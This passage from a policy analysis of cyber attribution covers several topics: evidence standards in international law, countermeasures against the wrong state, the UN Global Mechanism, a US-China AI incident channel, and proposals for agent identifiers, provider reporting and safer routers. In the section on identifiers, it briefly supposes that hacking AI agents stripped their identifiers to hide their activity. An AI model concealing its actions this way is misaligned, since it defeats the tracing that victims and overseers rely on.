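The 2015 experts agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated" but did not say to whom or how. Russia and China have often demanded proof from their accusers. Western governments mostly deny that the law requires them to publish any. Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, took this view in 2016, as did Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, in 2018. Germany's 2021 position paper also rejects a general duty to publish detailed evidence. Britain and the EU acted consistently with this position when they blamed Russia's FSB for the attack on Poland without explaining how they knew.

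The western view makes sense because it protects sources like the Dutch camera in Moscow, but it lets a state judge its own case. Egan answered that states must act reasonably on the information they have, and that the law can't demand absolute certainty. That standard gives outsiders no way to tell whether a particular accusation was reasonable.

A court would want more evidence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States tried to prove that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in the Gulf in 1988. It showed that other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The International Court of Justice called this highly suggestive but not conclusive. Shared code between two malicious programs is similar evidence, and attackers can copy code more easily than they can obtain another navy's mines.

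The Corfu Channel judgment is more encouraging for victims. Because Britain could not investigate inside Albania, the court let it rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A state that can't obtain the records of a company in Nanjing could make the same argument. But the court also held that a state's control of its territory doesn't by itself prove that it knew what was happening there.

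### Acting against the wrong state

Expelling diplomats or refusing visas is unfriendly but lawful, so a government can do either on weak evidence. Countermeasures, by contrast, are acts that would normally break international law, such as disabling another state's servers, and are lawful only because that state broke the law first. Under Article 49, the victim may take them only against the state responsible, to make it comply. The Commission warned that a state which misjudges the situation does so at its own risk and may itself become the wrongdoer.

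A government that often takes countermeasures risks hitting an innocent state even if it is highly confident each time. If it takes ten, is 90% sure of each attribution, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits an innocent state is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A government that keeps hacking back on its own best guess will eventually owe an innocent state an apology and compensation.

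Relays in other countries make a lawful response harder. Suppose the United States correctly blames Russia for an attack and then wipes 200 hijacked routers in Germany to stop it. Germany did nothing wrong, so Article 49 doesn't justify damage to German devices. The United States could ask for Germany's consent or plead necessity, which doesn't depend on anyone else's wrongdoing. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to prevent it, so a slow theft of files is unlikely to qualify.

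Under the Commission's articles, a state should also normally give notice and call on the wrongdoer to stop before it acts, except in urgent cases. Wright argued that Britain isn't always obliged to give notice, because a warning might reveal its capabilities.

### From working group to Global Mechanism

On 11 July 2025, after four years of talks, a UN working group adopted its final report by consensus (Meyer, 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The main result was an agreement to create a permanent UN forum on security in computer networks, known as the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the agreement in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and the forum began work in 2026.

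The Global Mechanism has spent much of its first year on procedure. Its March session ended without an agreed agenda after Iran and Russia asked for changes, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Delegates adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection when the first full plenary opened on 20 July. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, then disputed how the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, had appointed the leaders of two thematic groups. Others complained that some outside organisations faced objections to their accreditation. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute prepared with AI tools and then checked, describes both disputes.

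In the discussion of threats, several governments complained that states, criminals and activists were becoming harder to tell apart, and that states use proxies so they can deny involvement. France, Japan and Brazil were among those worried that AI speeds up attacks and lets groups with fewer resources carry them out.

Governments already have one modest tool, a directory of points of contact that lists officials they can reach during an incident. Germany could use it to send the notice about Karen's router. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information security association NAMIB, reports that Russia wants to improve the directory. Russia's larger aim is a set of legally binding agreements. These might give the norms more force, but without an accepted way to establish who broke them, a treaty would not resolve disputes about attribution.

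The Mechanism also decides by consensus. The civil society group Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that progress will slow if consensus comes to mean unanimity. This risk is especially clear for attribution, because any state that expects to be accused could then block stricter rules on proxies. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Mechanism will hold a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

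### An incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have separately agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported on 21 September that Washington was proposing a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "SI" ("super intelligence"), President Trump's name for AI.

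In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the US-China alert channel as a way to give prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, but he gave no start date or details of how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). According to a later report, neither government has said who would staff it (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that agreement doesn't cover a contractor whose AI agents steal files.

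The channel could help most with an accident. If a Chinese company's test agents broke into an American firm, a quick call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an attack by the Chinese state. But OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face only seven days after the attack ended, and a government can't report an accident until the company notices it and tells the government.

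An alert would also be hard to check. A state caught spying could use the channel to falsely claim that a test had gone wrong, and the victim would need the company's logs to tell that the claim was false. The channel would be more useful if an alert had to include some of those logs, but neither government has announced such a rule.

### An independent body to investigate

Two proposals from 2017 would make attribution at least partly independent of governments. *Stateless Attribution*, from the American research organisation RAND, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts from universities, companies and research groups, with no states as formal members. It would investigate major incidents and publish its findings for others to review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a body that included the public and private sectors, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy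 Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

A body like this could be useful when competent analysts disagree in public, as they do over the attack on Poland. It could ask both sides for the same data, state its confidence in a standard way and record how often its findings later proved wrong, which nobody does now. Its findings might also persuade governments that distrust Washington, London and Moscow equally.

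The cases that reached a named person or office mostly depended on court orders, intercepted communications or an inside source, and the proposed body would have none of these. The nuclear agency can inspect sites because states have signed agreements to let it in, but no state has agreed to let outsiders search the offices of its hackers. Microsoft's version, also still a proposal, would include governments, which might share more evidence but would also bring their own interests.

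In 2018 ICT4Peace, the foundation that published Meyer's paper, made a smaller proposal for a network of organisations that review one another's attributions. This seems the most practical proposal, since reviewers can find a bad inference without collecting their own evidence.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Another idea is to give each AI agent a cryptographic identity, a digital signature that links it to the person or company running it, and to keep a log of its actions that others can audit. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026 and within days had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by about 17,000 people. Identities that named the person running each account would cut the list of possible operators by almost 99%.

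The main objection comes from the same case. A badly configured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, and anyone who copied one could have acted as somebody else's agent. If investigators came to trust identifiers, a stolen one would make a better false flag than Russian comments in a program.

George would also leave the identifier out. If most honest agents carried one, a website could treat unsigned automated traffic with suspicion, but George's traffic comes out of Karen's router and can imitate an ordinary visitor. Identifiers would therefore help mainly with accidents and careless users. They might have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI on the first day, if the agents hadn't removed them to hide what they were doing. Csernatoni and Pawlak list identifiers among "emerging proposals", and making them compulsory would do little to deter an attacker.

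### Reports from AI providers

AI companies could be required to report hacking by their customers in a fixed format that separates what they saw from what they infer. A standard form would make gaps like those in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 obvious. If several companies reported to one authority, it could also link the activity of an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts.

Privacy is one objection, and false alarms are another. Suppose a company has a million accounts and hackers use 100 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the hackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, many of them professional security testers. The authority would receive 90 correct reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than 2% would be correct. Human review before each report would help, but the company would again be deciding what the authority sees. Strict reporting would also push careful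 attackers towards open-weight models sooner.

Reporting of misuse is still mostly voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it defines these by harms such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft of documents may not qualify. California's threshold is higher. A narrow duty to preserve the logs of accounts banned for hacking, and to hand them over when a court asks, would avoid most false alarms and lose little that is useful to investigators.

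### Safer routers

Rules for routers have advanced further than the other proposals. Since April 2024 British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet and required sellers to state how long they will supply security updates. From December 2027 the EU's stricter Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build in basic security and normally to provide updates for at least five years.

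These rules address the factory passwords and missing updates that let hackers into the Moobot and KV routers. But they mostly affect new devices, and Karen may keep her old router for another ten years. They also do little about proxy code hidden in phone and television apps, and attackers can choose relays in countries without such laws.

More secure routers would make covert networks smaller and more expensive, but they would not help identify the attacker. To do that, they would have to record the connections they relay, which neither law requires of household devices. These logs would also record the household's own online activity, so a government that required them would be asking millions of uninvolved people to give up some privacy for the rare occasion when a stranger uses their router.
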